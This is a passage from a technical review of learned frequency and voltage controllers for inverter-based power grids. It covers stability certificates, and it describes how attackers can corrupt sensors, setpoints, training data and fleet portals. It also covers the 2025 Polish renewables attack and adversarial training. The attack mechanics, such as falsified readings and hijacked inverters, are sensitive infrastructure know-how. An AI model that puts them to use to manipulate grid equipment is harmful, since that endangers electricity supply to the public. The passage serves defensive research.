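The tests used a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid with 10 generators and included details missing from the proof, such as turbines and phase-locked loops. The learned curves had an average cost 11.4% below that of linear droop with optimised gains, a fairer baseline than the untuned controllers used in many studies. The monotone networks trained with REINFORCE had a cost about 6% below droop's, so roughly half of the improvement came from the training method. After a sudden load increase of 0.05 pu, peak frequency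 deviations were similar under the learned curves and linear droop, but the learned curves required much less control action from the inverters.

Cui and colleagues also trained an ordinary network without the monotone structure. Its training loss converged too, but it caused large oscillations in the test. An instability that takes longer than two seconds to grow would barely show up in the two-second training runs.

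### Restoring the nominal frequency

Primary control leaves the frequency at 59.7 Hz in the example, and secondary control must return it to 60 Hz. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) places a monotone network inside a secondary controller that also divides the work at the lowest total cost. The network changes how quickly the controller approaches the lowest-cost division but does not change the division itself.

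In one test on the 39-bus model, the largest frequency deviation was 6% smaller than with a linear version of the controller, and the control cost was 8% lower. The settling measure fell from 7.1 to 4.4 seconds. The proof holds from any starting point, but only in a linearised model. The design also loses some of the simplicity of primary control because neighbouring buses have to exchange internal variables. The controller also has to infer the power imbalance, which can't be measured directly, from the rate of change of frequency and known values of inertia and damping.

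### Imitating an optimiser in a microgrid

A stable system's frequency nadir can still fall below a limit. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve both stability and a nadir above the limit in microgrids with diesel generators and wind turbines. A wind turbine can briefly supply extra power by slowing its rotor, and the neural network sets how much extra power it supplies.

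The network learns to imitate an optimiser that runs offline on a simplified model of one diesel generator and one wind turbine. For each of many sampled disturbances, the optimiser calculates the smallest control effort that keeps the frequency above a limit, within bounds on the control signal and its rate of change. The optimiser receives the size of the disturbance as an input. No controller has this information in operation, so the network uses four measurements instead: the diesel generator's frequency, mechanical power and valve position, and the wind turbine's rotor speed.

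A linear controller shows why imitation needs a stability condition. When it was trained to copy the expert for one disturbance, it kept the frequency nadir above the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge. With a stability condition added, the frequency settled. However, the linear controller could not copy the expert across disturbances of different sizes, which is the reason to use a neural network.

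Kamal and colleagues certify the network with the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where x lists the four measurements as deviations and P is a matrix. The network's only nonlinear parts are its activation functions, and the output of each one stays between two straight lines. Training looks for weights and a matrix P that make V decrease at every step for any functions within those lines. This condition is a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers can check. Training alternates between copying the expert more closely and satisfying the inequality, and stops when the mismatch between the two is small enough. An engineer would still have to check the inequality for the final weights, because the remaining mismatch means they may not satisfy it.

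This certificate is narrower than a monotone one because it depends on the parameter values of the simplified model. A different inertia or governor setting requires a new check. The inequality also has no disturbance term, so it shows that the microgrid returns to normal once a disturbance is over, but not how far the frequency falls in the meantime.

Despite its title, the paper proves no bound on frequency. The limit, 59.5 Hz in the main tests, applies to the expert, and the network keeps frequency above it only as far as it copies the expert accurately. In some runs on the simplified model, frequency fell slightly below the limit. Kamal and colleagues argue that such short violations would not normally trip load-shedding relays, and suggest training with a stricter limit to leave a margin.

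They then tested the controller in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. After a sudden 0.75 MW imbalance, the frequency nadir was about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. The nadir was also about 59.5 Hz at 0.65 and 0.70 MW, because the controller gave more support in larger disturbances. Two controllers at different buses kept both diesel generators within the limit without exchanging data. The certificate covers only a single pair of machines, so the simulation is the only evidence for this two-controller result.

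### Delay, power and energy

The voltage proofs limit how steep a response may be, while the frequency theorem has no such limit. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) notes the same about linear droop: in the simplest model, every positive gain is stable. This is a property of the model, in which inverters respond instantly. Real inverters respond late because of digital control, communication and the filtering of measurements, as *Admissible Unit Range of Plug-and-Play Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Systems Under Delay* (2026) lists. If the inverters in the one-bus example respond to an old frequency reading, the longest delay that the grid can tolerate is:

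| Response gain | M = 8 seconds | M = 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.68 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| 100 | 0.13 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

A steep learned segment is therefore most dangerous on a grid with little inertia, which is also where frequency control relies most on inverters. Controllers should be tested across the full range of expected delays, not just at the longest, because *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (2025) shows that some systems become unstable at one delay and stable again at a longer one. *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids* (2019) reports that in secondary control, the tolerable delay also shrinks as the controller corrects accumulated error more strongly.

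The proof by Cui and colleagues still holds when inverters have power limits, because a response that levels off never weakens, but it does not guarantee an acceptable final frequency. If the inverters can supply at most 0.095 pu and the grid loses 0.15 pu, the frequency in the model settles at 56.7 Hz. Load shedding would have started long before that, and PRC-029-1 would no longer require plants to stay connected.

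The proof does not account for stored energy. If a battery runs empty before other plants take over, its response drops to zero while the frequency is still low. *A Data-driven Nonlinear Recharge Controller for Energy Storage in Frequency Regulation* (2021) examines how a battery's capacity and initial charge affect the best control policy, but a fixed curve based only on frequency ignores both. The wind turbines that Kamal and colleagues study have even less stored energy. A 1 MW rotor that stores enough energy for 4 seconds at full output holds 4 megajoules. Supplying an extra 0.1 MW for 10 seconds uses a quarter of that and slows the rotor by about 13%, if the wind covers only the normal output. The turbine later has to take power back to regain its speed. Kamal and colleagues' optimiser has no explicit lower limit on rotor speed.

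### Voltage and neighbouring inverters

The theorem of Cui and colleagues assumes that every bus voltage stays at 1 pu and that lines lose no power. If the voltage at both ends of a line falls to 0.9 pu, the line's maximum power transfer drops by 19%, which weakens the coupling that keeps generators synchronized. The model also assumes that power flows adjust instantly. *Certifying Frequency Stability for Systems with Line Dynamics and Heterogeneous Bus Dynamics* (2026) includes line dynamics and finds that ordinary droop control can then be unstable. Adding virtual inertia does not always help, and where it does, it may require impractically large power reserves.

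The inverter's fast control loops can also interact with the grid in ways that make the current oscillate, which the swing equation cannot predict. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, trained an agent to support frequency with a battery behind a grid-following converter. In hardware tests without a stability check, some of the agent's operating points caused such oscillations. They added a check that moves each unsafe operating point to a nearby stable one. In simulation, the largest frequency deviation was 0.44 Hz with the check, 0.40 Hz without it and 0.73 Hz without the battery. In one hardware case, the check reduced the active current from 18.0 to 13.1 amperes.

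Liu and colleagues call this a guarantee of 100% stability, but the check relies on a neural network that correctly classified 99.64% of validation samples for one converter. The check could also conflict with the monotone condition. If it allows less power for a large request than for a smaller one, the inverter's response weakens as the deviation grows, and the energy proof no longer applies.

Grid-forming inverters need a separate analysis because they don't respond to a frequency reading. They set their own frequency, as in the droop equations of *Quantification and Regulation of Energy Reserves for Distributed Frequency and Voltage Control* (2026). Whether several of them are stable together depends on the network, the operating point and the inverters' dynamics. *A graph-theoretic view on the small-signal stability of inverter-based power grids* (2026) shows this with an exact criterion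 for lossless grids. Simpler tests that use only local data reject some stable grids. *Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) proposes testing groups of inverters as a compromise.

A local test can also wrongly indicate that a grid is stable. According to *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026), a certificate derived for a lightly loaded grid can overstate stability when the grid is under stress. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* describes certificates for mixed grids with realistic inverter controls, voltage dynamics, delays and limits as an open problem.

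### False frequency readings

The energy proof assumes that each inverter responds to the true local frequency, which holds only approximately even without an attacker. *Performance tradeoffs of dynamically controlled grid-connected inverters in low inertia power systems* (Jiang, Pates and Mallada, 2017) notes that frequency measurements are usually noisy and that inverters act on them late. It finds that a controller should react to the trend in frequency when power disturbances are the main problem, but smooth its response when noise or delay is the main problem. The curves of Cui and colleagues can do neither because they use only the latest reading.

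A deliberate error can be much larger. Suppose the one-bus example has no power imbalance, but an attacker makes every inverter's frequency reading 0.3 Hz too high. The inverters cut their output, and the frequency settles 0.285 Hz below nominal. If the attacker reaches only inverters that provide a tenth of the total response, the drop is about 0.03 Hz, because the others raise their output as the frequency falls. With an incremental voltage rule, by contrast, one false reading can move the local voltage by the full error.

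An attacker can do more harm by changing the false value continuously. If an inverter's reading always shows the opposite of the true deviation, the inverter adds energy to every swing. In the one-bus model, the grid becomes unstable when such readings reverse just over half of the total response. With several buses, a smaller share could be enough, depending on its location, to sustain a swing between regions, like the one at 0.2 Hz before the Iberian blackout. The monotone structure does not protect against this, because every inverter still responds correctly to the reading it receives.

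## How false data and false commands reach a learned controller

An attacker could mislead a learned controller by falsifying sensor readings, by inserting false data or commands at any other device, link or file between the sensor and the inverter, or by tampering with the material the controller learned from.

### Where the loop can be corrupted

Each control step starts with a measurement, which attackers falsified in the earlier examples. Agents that cooperate also exchange messages. *Auxiliary Network-Enabled Attack Detection and Resilient Control of Islanded AC Microgrid* (2024) describes inverters that send one another their frequency and average active power. False messages can keep such a microgrid from settling, or even destabilise it, without being detected.

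The inverter receives the agent's output as a setpoint or reference. If the agent runs inside the inverter, an attacker has to break into that one device. If it runs on a utility's or manufacturer's server, an attacker who takes over the server can command every inverter connected to it without deceiving the agent.

Other falsehoods act more slowly. An altered volt-var curve can go unnoticed for a long time. A false network record, such as a wrong switch position, has the same effect as the outdated reactance in the voltage example. False training data distorts the policy before anyone installs it.

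| Point | Who usually controls it | Typical reach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The plant's owner | One plant and its electrical neighbours |
| Message between agents | The owners at both ends and the network provider | The receiving agents, then others as they pass information on |
| Setpoint or reference | The operator, aggregator or manufacturer that sends it | One inverter, or all those that one server commands |
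| Stored curve | Whoever has permission to change settings | One inverter, or a fleet if the change is a bulk update |
| Network record | The utility | Every controller whose settings depend on the record |
| Training data | The developer and whoever supplies the data | Every plant that receives the policy |
| Model update | The developer or manufacturer, and in joint learning each participant | Every plant that installs the update |

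The inverter's phase-locked loop and firmware lie below all of these. Tampering with either affects the inverter whether or not its controller is learned.

Charalambos Konstantinou, who studies attacks on inverters at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, told pv magazine that the harm grows with the scale of the attack. One compromised inverter may cause a financial loss or poor power quality nearby. An attacker who controls 5 or 10% of a feeder's capacity can threaten voltage limits, and an attack across a manufacturer's installed base can threaten the stability of the whole system. The low threshold for voltage fits the physics, since inverters across the whole grid can compensate for a few false frequency readings, but few other inverters on a feeder may be close enough to help with voltage.

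### A false reference in the two-inverter microgrid

In the two-inverter microgrid, both references stand at 60.3 Hz after secondary control has acted. Each inverter supplies 50 kW and the frequency is 60 Hz. Suppose somebody adds a false 0.12 Hz to the first inverter's reference, which becomes 60.42 Hz. The two inverters still have to settle at a common frequency, so

60.42 − 0.006 P₁ = 60.3 − 0.006 P₂, which gives P₁ − P₂ = 20 kW.

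The load is still 100 kW, so the first inverter supplies 60 kW and the second 40 kW. The frequency settles at 60.42 − 0.006 × 60 = 60.06 Hz. The frequency has changed by 0.1%, while the first inverter's output has risen by 20%.

The shallow droop slope causes this difference. With a droop of 1%, a frequency change of 0.6 Hz corresponds to an inverter's full rating, so even a small error in a reference can change the output by many kilowatts. In a microgrid with N identical inverters, falsely raising one inverter's reference by b raises the frequency by b/N and that inverter's output by (1 − 1/N) b/m, where m is the droop slope. With ten inverters, the same 0.12 Hz would raise the frequency by only 0.012 Hz but the first inverter's output by 18 kW. In a larger microgrid, the error is therefore harder to detect from the frequency and changes the affected inverter's output more.

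Secondary control then measures 60.06 Hz and lowers both references by 0.06 Hz. This returns the frequency to exactly 60 Hz, so the frequency no longer shows any sign of the manipulation, but the split stays at 60/40. The learned secondary controller from the first example, whose reward depended only on frequency, would receive the highest possible reward. If the load later rose to 190 kW, the first inverter would have to deliver 105 kW, more than its rating, while the second delivered 85 kW.

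An operator who compared the two power readings would find the problem at once if the readings were true. Many secondary controllers use such readings to share the load equally. If the first inverter's message understates its output by 20 kW, a controller that equalises the reported figures will produce the same 60/40 split. Both inverters then report 40 kW at 60 Hz, and only a separate measurement of the 100 kW load reveals that 20 kW are missing from the reports. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) cites earlier research with the same result on larger microgrids, where small false signals in secondary control spread through the network and change how the inverters share power.

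### The 2021 study

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of learned controllers under manipulation. (This is not the group behind PowerNet.) In their voltage task, an agent set the active and reactive power of generators and batteries on networks of 6 and 39 buses. They trained one agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and another with A2C, a related actor-critic algorithm, and compared them with model predictive control (MPC) that used a simplified model of the grid.

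The simulated attacker could falsify the agent's observations by up to 5%. It could see those observations and test the agent's responses, but it had neither the agent's weights nor a model of the grid. Chen and colleagues compared random errors with targeted errors of the same size, chosen to change the agent's action as much as possible. The table shows the average reward over 200 test samples, where values closer to zero are better.

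| Network and controller | True data | Random errors | Targeted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses, MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the 39-bus grid, random errors lowered the A2C agent's performance by 0.8 points, while targeted errors lowered it by 6.8. A developer who tested the agent only with random errors would have concluded that it was fairly robust.

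The lost reward corresponded to physical harm. In one 6-bus simulation, the attacker used false data to try to overload a particular line. The PPO agent responded by charging a battery during peak load, and the line was overloaded for more than 8 of the 24 hours tested.

In the second task, a D3QN agent, which estimates the value of each possible action, had to keep a grid running by switching lines and splitting buses. Its average reward fell from 202 to 169 with random errors in its inputs and to 42 with targeted ones. Several of the best actions had almost the same estimated value, so a slight error was enough to change the agent's choice.

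The numbers are rough because the PPO agent's reward on 39 buses varied widely under targeted errors, with a standard deviation of 12.5. The agent also did better with random errors than with true data, which suggests that its training had not gone well. None of the agents had any protection, such as slope limits like those in the stability proofs or training on false data. The results show how badly a standard agent from 2021 could fail, but they are not a forecast for a carefully designed one.

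### Newer measurements

Standard agents have remained vulnerable to false data. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained an agent in the PowerGym environment to set solar inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries once an hour on a 123-bus feeder. Their attacker had full knowledge of the agent's policy and could shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 pu.

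With true readings, the agent caused an average of 0.54 voltage violations per hourly step. A simple targeted attack raised this to 2.50, and a more refined one raised it to 4.53. However, the average reward fell more under the simple attack (from −7.1 to −23.3) than under the refined one (to −20.0). The reward also counts power losses and equipment wear, so a test that measures only reward can underestimate the danger to voltage. Chung and Zhang then trained agents on such false readings, which made the agents far more resistant.

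The attacker's skill matters as much as the size of the errors. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested an agent that recommends changes to a 14-bus grid's layout to relieve overloaded lines. The agent's total reward and time to grid failure mostly stayed above 90% of normal, both under random errors and under an attack that shifted every input by up to 10% at every step. An attacker that was trained by reinforcement learning and could choose when to act pushed both below 30%. But this attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, so a basic plausibility check might have stopped part of the attack.

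A controller that passes one such test can still fail another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, three of them inverter voltage control. Agents that coped with disturbed actions across the whole group sometimes failed when a single agent received false observations. In half of the tasks, the training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Developers often have all agents share the same network weights because this simplifies training, but it tended to reduce robustness, and it gives every inverter the same flaws.

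### What learning adds to older weaknesses

False data also misleads conventional controllers. MPC, for example, optimises its actions for the grid state it receives, even when that state is false. In the 2021 study, targeted errors reduced MPC's reward by about 1.0 point on 39 buses, compared with 6.8 for A2C and 12.5 for PPO.

Droop control has the same weakness. *DynaTrust-VVC* (Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava, 2026) simulated false voltage readings on a 123-bus feeder where ten solar inverters used a droop rule with a limited correction agreed among neighbours. The attacks distorted the inverters' reactive power, yet without any defence an average of 99.6% of buses stayed within 5% of nominal voltage. This does not prove that droop is safer than Chung and Zhang's agent, because the attack on several buses shifted readings by 0.035 pu at only three of them, whereas Chung and Zhang allowed errors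 almost three times as large at every bus.

Readings from neighbouring buses can help expose a false one, since a passing cloud changes the voltage at several buses, while tampering with one meter changes only that meter's reading. But when Rafy and colleagues falsified three neighbouring readings together, the readings agreed with one another, and a detector with fixed trust in its neighbours missed the attack in all 27 runs. A version that also compared each neighbour's report with the voltage change predicted from power flows detected it within a minute in every run. Coordinated false data is therefore a problem for any controller that relies on its neighbours' readings.

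Learning can also make the effect of a false reading harder to predict. With a fixed curve, an engineer can calculate in advance how much a false reading can change the output. Under the example volt-var curve, an error of 0.035 pu changes the inverter's reactive power by at most 26% of its rating. An ordinary neural network may respond steeply to some combinations of inputs and hardly at all to others, and engineers have to search to find the steep regions. The networks with built-in slope limits avoid this problem because the limits bound how much a false reading can change the output.

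Chen and colleagues describe the model as a new exposed layer on top of hardware and software. A learned policy is also harder to inspect than a volt-var curve. An engineer who suspects tampering can read the five voltages that define the curve and judge whether they make sense, but can't easily do the same with a policy's thousands of weights. The engineer can check that the policy file matches the approved version, but if the training data was false, the approved version is already corrupt.

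The effects of false data can also outlast the attack. If an agent keeps learning in operation, false readings may change its policy, and it will act on the changed policy until it relearns or an engineer restores an earlier copy. A droop controller, by contrast, returns to normal as soon as its readings are true again.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

The best-documented attack on renewable plants took place in Poland on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms that day. The attackers damaged equipment in the substations where the farms connect to the grid, including the controllers that pass readings and commands between each farm and its distribution operator. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control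 them remotely, but the farms kept generating.

Jay Johnson, chief technology officer of the security company DERSec, told pv magazine that the attackers had not touched the inverters. CERT Polska found that they had enough access to risk interrupting generation. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Weak passwords made the campaign easier. Many devices still had their factory logins, and CERT Polska notes that the industry commonly uses the same accounts at several sites. One stolen password can therefore give an attacker access to many plants. Tjhay and colleagues concentrated on false inputs partly because they expected the systems that carry out an agent's commands to meet high security standards, but sharing accounts across sites weakens that assumption.

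The attackers destroyed communication rather than falsifying it, which tests a learned controller differently. An agent at each plant could have kept working from local readings. A central agent would have lost contact with all 30 farms at once, and its last setpoints would have stayed in force unless the plants had a local fallback rule.

The same campaign also hit plants that supply heat and electricity. At a large one, security software blocked the destructive program. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the steam turbine shut down at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, but the operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed the attack on a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed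 it, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### Vulnerabilities in inverter products

In 2025, the security company Forescout disclosed 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three of the world's ten largest solar inverter vendors: Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some of these could have let attackers manipulate how devices work. SecurityWeek reports that Forescout had already catalogued more than 90 other vulnerabilities in solar power products. One home system produces little power, but Forescout points out that home systems together produce dozens of gigawatts.

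The count of vulnerabilities does not measure how often attackers have used them. So far, attackers have mostly reached the equipment around the inverters. In 2024, they compromised about 800 solar monitoring devices in Japan and, according to trade press reports, gained access to the monitoring dashboards of 22 clients of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis.

Johnson considers online fleet-management portals a greater risk than access to individual devices, because an attacker could use a portal to change the settings of hundreds of thousands of inverters at once. His company sells intrusion detection for such equipment, so he has a commercial interest, but he also warns against sensationalism and says no such attack has happened yet.

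Attacks on power grids can cause physical harm, and *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites those on Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 as the most notable examples. But neither the Polish attack nor the 46 vulnerabilities involved a learned grid controller, and there is no publicly documented attack on one. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of safety, because researchers have tested such controllers almost entirely in simulation and attackers have had few real ones to target.

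## Training agents to withstand and counter manipulation

To prepare an agent for manipulation, developers can train it to keep the grid within limits while some of its own readings are false, or to use the inverters an attacker does not control to offset those the attacker does. An agent with only the first kind of training may not respond effectively to a hijacked inverter nearby, and one with only the second usually depends on its own readings being correct.

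### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost when all readings are true. Adversarial training adds a simulated attacker who falsifies the readings, which turns the task into a minimum-maximum problem:

min over θ of max over η of C(θ, η), with |ηᵢ| ≤ δ for every reading i.

Here θ denotes the policy's weights, η the errors the attacker adds to the readings, δ the largest error allowed, and C the cost, which is the negative of the total reward. The attacker chooses the errors that raise the cost the most, and training adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case cost.

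Suppose a sensor at a bus reads 0.97 pu. The agent can leave the voltage alone without penalty, or raise it by 0.02 pu and incur a 1-point penalty for equipment wear. A voltage below 0.95 pu incurs a 10-point penalty. If the reading is accurate, the agent should do nothing. But if an attacker can shift the reading by 0.03 pu, the true voltage may be 0.94 pu. Doing nothing then incurs the 10-point penalty, while raising the voltage to 0.96 pu incurs only 1 point. Adversarial training favours raising the voltage, so the agent incurs that 1 point every time the sensor reads 0.97 pu, even without an attack. Greater robustness should therefore normally mean worse performance when readings are accurate.

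### The 123-bus voltage study

Chung and Zhang applied this idea to their 123-bus agent, which controls 20 solar inverters among other devices. A neural network estimates the value of each available setting, and the agent picks the settings with the highest values. The network's inputs are the bus voltages, the batteries' charge and the devices' previous settings. The attacker can falsify only the voltages, each by up to 0.1 pu, so a bus at 1.00 pu could read anything from 0.90 to 1.10 pu. This bound is generous, since the whole normal band is 0.1 pu wide.

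In the refined attack from the earlier comparison, known as projected gradient descent, the attacker uses the network's weights to find the action that the network rates lowest. For each voltage reading, the attacker calculates whether a small increase or decrease would push the agent towards that action, and moves the reading by 0.0125 pu in that direction. The attacker repeats this 20 times, limiting the total error in each reading to 0.1 pu. The simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of up to 0.1 pu. It pushed 92% of the readings to the maximum error and the refined attack only 44%, yet the refined attack caused more voltage violations. A check for large errors alone would therefore catch less of the more dangerous attack.

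Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. The agent saw only true readings for the first 1,000, because strong attacks early in training had made learning unstable. After that, the algorithm replaced the readings that followed an action with falsified ones about half the time. It then updated the value of the action towards

r + γ × (the highest value the network assigns to any action, given the false readings).

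The reward r still came from the simulated feeder's true response. An action therefore lost value if false readings could make the next hour look much worse. This method only approximates the maximum in the formula, because the attacker works one hour at a time and relies on the agent's own estimates of harm.

Chung and Zhang trained one agent on true readings, one on the simple attack and one on the refined attack, then tested them on 50 days with load profiles not used in training. The table shows the average daily reward and the total number of voltage violations under attack.

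| Agent trained on | Reward, true readings | Reward, simple attack | Reward, refined attack | Violations, simple attack | Violations, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Simple attack | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| Refined attack | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

The agent trained on the refined attack kept every voltage within limits under both attacks. The agent trained on the simple attack was safe against that attack but still had about five violations a day under the refined attack. A developer who had tested this second agent only against the attack used in its training would have missed those violations.

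Training with false readings did not appear to worsen normal operation, since the reward with true readings rose from −7.11 to −6.73. However, the agent trained on true readings was a weak baseline. It averaged 13 violations a day without any attack, so it had not learned to control the feeder properly. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false readings helped the other two agents by exposing them to a wider range of conditions. If so, better ordinary training might have produced the same gain, and the effect of hardening on a well-trained agent's normal performance remains unknown. They also report the two hardened agents' violations only under attack, and do not compare the agents with a fixed volt-var curve.

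The hardened agents still performed worse under attack. The refined attack lowered the best agent's reward by 26%. That agent also changed an average of 8.7 device settings per hour under the simple attack and 6.2 under the refined one. An attacker who cannot push the voltage out of range may still wear out equipment by causing such changes.

Surprisingly, an agent can still control voltage when every voltage reading may be wrong by the width of the normal band. It may have learned to rely more on the battery levels and device settings, which the attacker could not alter. An agent that ignored its voltage readings entirely would be immune to false ones but would also fail to respond to a real voltage problem. Tests on ordinary days, with loads between 80 and 120% of the standard profiles, can't rule out that the agent ignores its voltage readings. A test with true readings and a sudden, unfamiliar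 change in the feeder would be more informative.

Chung and Zhang also describe two related designs from other groups. The first penalises solar inverter agents during training if disturbed readings change their actions too much. The penalty serves a similar purpose to the slope limits in the stability proofs, but it does not guarantee stability. The second trains a defending agent to counter an attacking agent that searches for the smallest changes in droop slopes that destabilise a microgrid.

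### Sound inverters against hijacked ones

Roberts, Ngo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, assume that an attacker already controls some of a feeder's solar inverters. ("DER" stands for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar.) The attacker makes the voltage oscillate by shifting those inverters' volt-var and volt-watt curves and making them steeper. Agents at the other inverters then shift their own curves to stop the oscillation.

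The simple stability rule for inverters that share a connection point shows how this can work. Suppose there are ten inverters, and for each one the slope of its curve times the shared reactance is 0.08. The total is 0.8, below the limit of 1. If an attacker triples the slope of three inverters, the total becomes

7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 = 1.28,

and the voltage starts to swing. The other seven can shift their curves so that the present voltage falls on the flat middle part, where the slope is zero. The total drops to 0.72 and the swings die out, as long as the voltage does not move much.

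This no longer works with five hijacked inverters, because those five alone contribute 1.2. The uncompromised inverters then have to supply or absorb enough reactive power to move the voltage away from the steep part of the hijacked inverters' curves.

Each agent measures how strongly the voltage at its terminals oscillates. A filter removes the steady part of the voltage, squares the rest and smooths the result. The agent also receives the recent peak of this measure, the reactive power available without cutting solar output, and its previous action. Every 35 seconds, it can shift both curves by up to 0.05 pu in either direction. The reward penalises oscillation, changes of setting, distance from the default curves and lost solar output.

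The agent does not need to identify the hijacked inverters or even detect the attack. Roberts and colleagues point out that it could also help when an innocent change causes oscillations, for example when an operator connects two microgrids whose controllers were tuned separately.

The agent was trained on a 37-bus feeder with a solar inverter at every bus that serves load. In each 700-second simulation, the attacker took over between 15% and 50% of the inverter capacity. Using a single agent, which received the average observations of all uncompromised inverters, simplified training. Each of these inverters then got a copy of the agent that used only local observations. Training took one hour.

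In a test at 9 a.m., the attacker hijacked 20% of the capacity 200 seconds into the run. The agents shifted their curves shortly after 250 seconds, and the oscillation stopped almost immediately, with no loss of solar output. They also stopped an attack on 45% of the capacity around noon, but had to cut active power to do it. Once the hijacked inverters were back on their original settings, the agents returned to their default curves.

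The difference between morning and noon comes from the inverter ratings. Each inverter was rated 10% above the peak output of its panels. At full sun, an inverter whose panels peak at 1 pu has √(1.1² − 1²), or 0.46 pu, left for reactive power. At half output it has 0.98 pu. Cutting the noon output by 20% raises the available reactive power from 0.46 to 0.75 pu.

The agents respond too slowly for a fast cascade. The voltage oscillated for about 50 seconds before they acted, whereas the main wave of trips in Spain in 2025 took about 21 seconds. Roberts and colleagues intended the agents for sustained problems and did not want them to interfere with the inverters' normal response to short faults.

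Arnold and colleagues returned to the problem with a simpler training method. It changes the policy's weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, simulates both versions, and moves the weights towards the better one. They used it to train a linear policy, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, and the policy learned to stop oscillations with 10 to 40% of the capacity hijacked during training. Like a volt-var curve, a linear policy is also easy to inspect for tampering.

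Arnold and colleagues needed a neural network to counter attacks that make the voltages of the three phases unequal. They measure this imbalance as the largest difference between one phase's voltage and the average of the three, divided by that average. If the phases are at 1.02, 0.99 and 0.99 pu, the imbalance is 2%. When attackers hijacked 30% of the capacity, the agents reduced the largest imbalance on the feeder from 3% to less than 1%.

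Both papers illustrate their results with individual simulations and do not report a success rate over a large set of attacks. Arnold and colleagues also explicitly assume that enough uncompromised inverters remain to counter the attack, and the whole approach depends on this assumption.

### Correcting false setpoints in microgrids

The microgrid agents of Mukherjee and colleagues add a correction to the same setpoint that the attacker has falsified. Each grid-forming inverter follows the droop rule with these setpoints:

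P_set = P_base + P_attack + P_res

V_set = V_base + V_attack + V_res

P_base and V_base are the intended values, P_attack and V_attack are the attacker's changes, and P_res and V_res are the agent's corrections. A perfect correction would be equal and opposite to the attack. In the two-inverter microgrid, adding a false 0.12 Hz to one inverter's frequency reference had the same effect as adding a false 20 kW to its power setpoint, so a correction of −20 kW would have restored the equal split of power.

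However, the agent does not receive P_attack or V_attack, so it has to infer the correction from its measurements. An agent that measured only frequency, for example, could not have inferred the −20 kW. The equations cover both power and voltage, but the tests used only false voltage setpoints, and the agents corrected only voltage.

The test network was a modified 123-bus feeder divided into three connected microgrids. Each microgrid had a 600 kW grid-forming inverter, a 350 kW grid-following inverter, a 600 kVA synchronous generator and its own agent. The agent received the three phase voltages at both inverters and corrected the setpoint of the grid-forming inverter. The agents trained on seven attack scenarios, each with one compromised inverter. They shared their critics' weights but not their raw data. Sharing weights carries its own risks if one participant is compromised.

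After an attack, the reward penalises the difference between each voltage and its value before the attack. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of this reward, which dropped the penalty once the voltage was back within 1% of that value. Both versions also penalise the agent for acting when there is no attack. But an operator who deliberately lowers a setpoint changes the voltages just as an attacker would, and an agent that receives only voltages can't distinguish the two. Without a separate signal for legitimate changes, the agent may counteract the operator's change.

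Mukherjee and colleagues tested the later version in 300 simulated attack scenarios. Their histogram of the results shows most rewards near the top of the range and a tail of poor ones. They describe this as a high success rate but do not give the rate, so it is unclear how often the agents failed or how badly.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested the trained agents on a real-time simulator, which calculated the grid's electrical behaviour in steps of 50 microseconds and included fast effects that the training simulator left out. The agents ran in separate software, received measurements over a network link and sent setpoints back. Mukherjee and colleagues call this a hardware-in-the-loop test, but the inverters, generators and loads were all models inside the simulator. They had also matched the inverter and generator models to those used in training. The test therefore supports the claim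 that the agents can work in real time with more detailed physics, but it does not show whether they can handle a real inverter that differs from its model.

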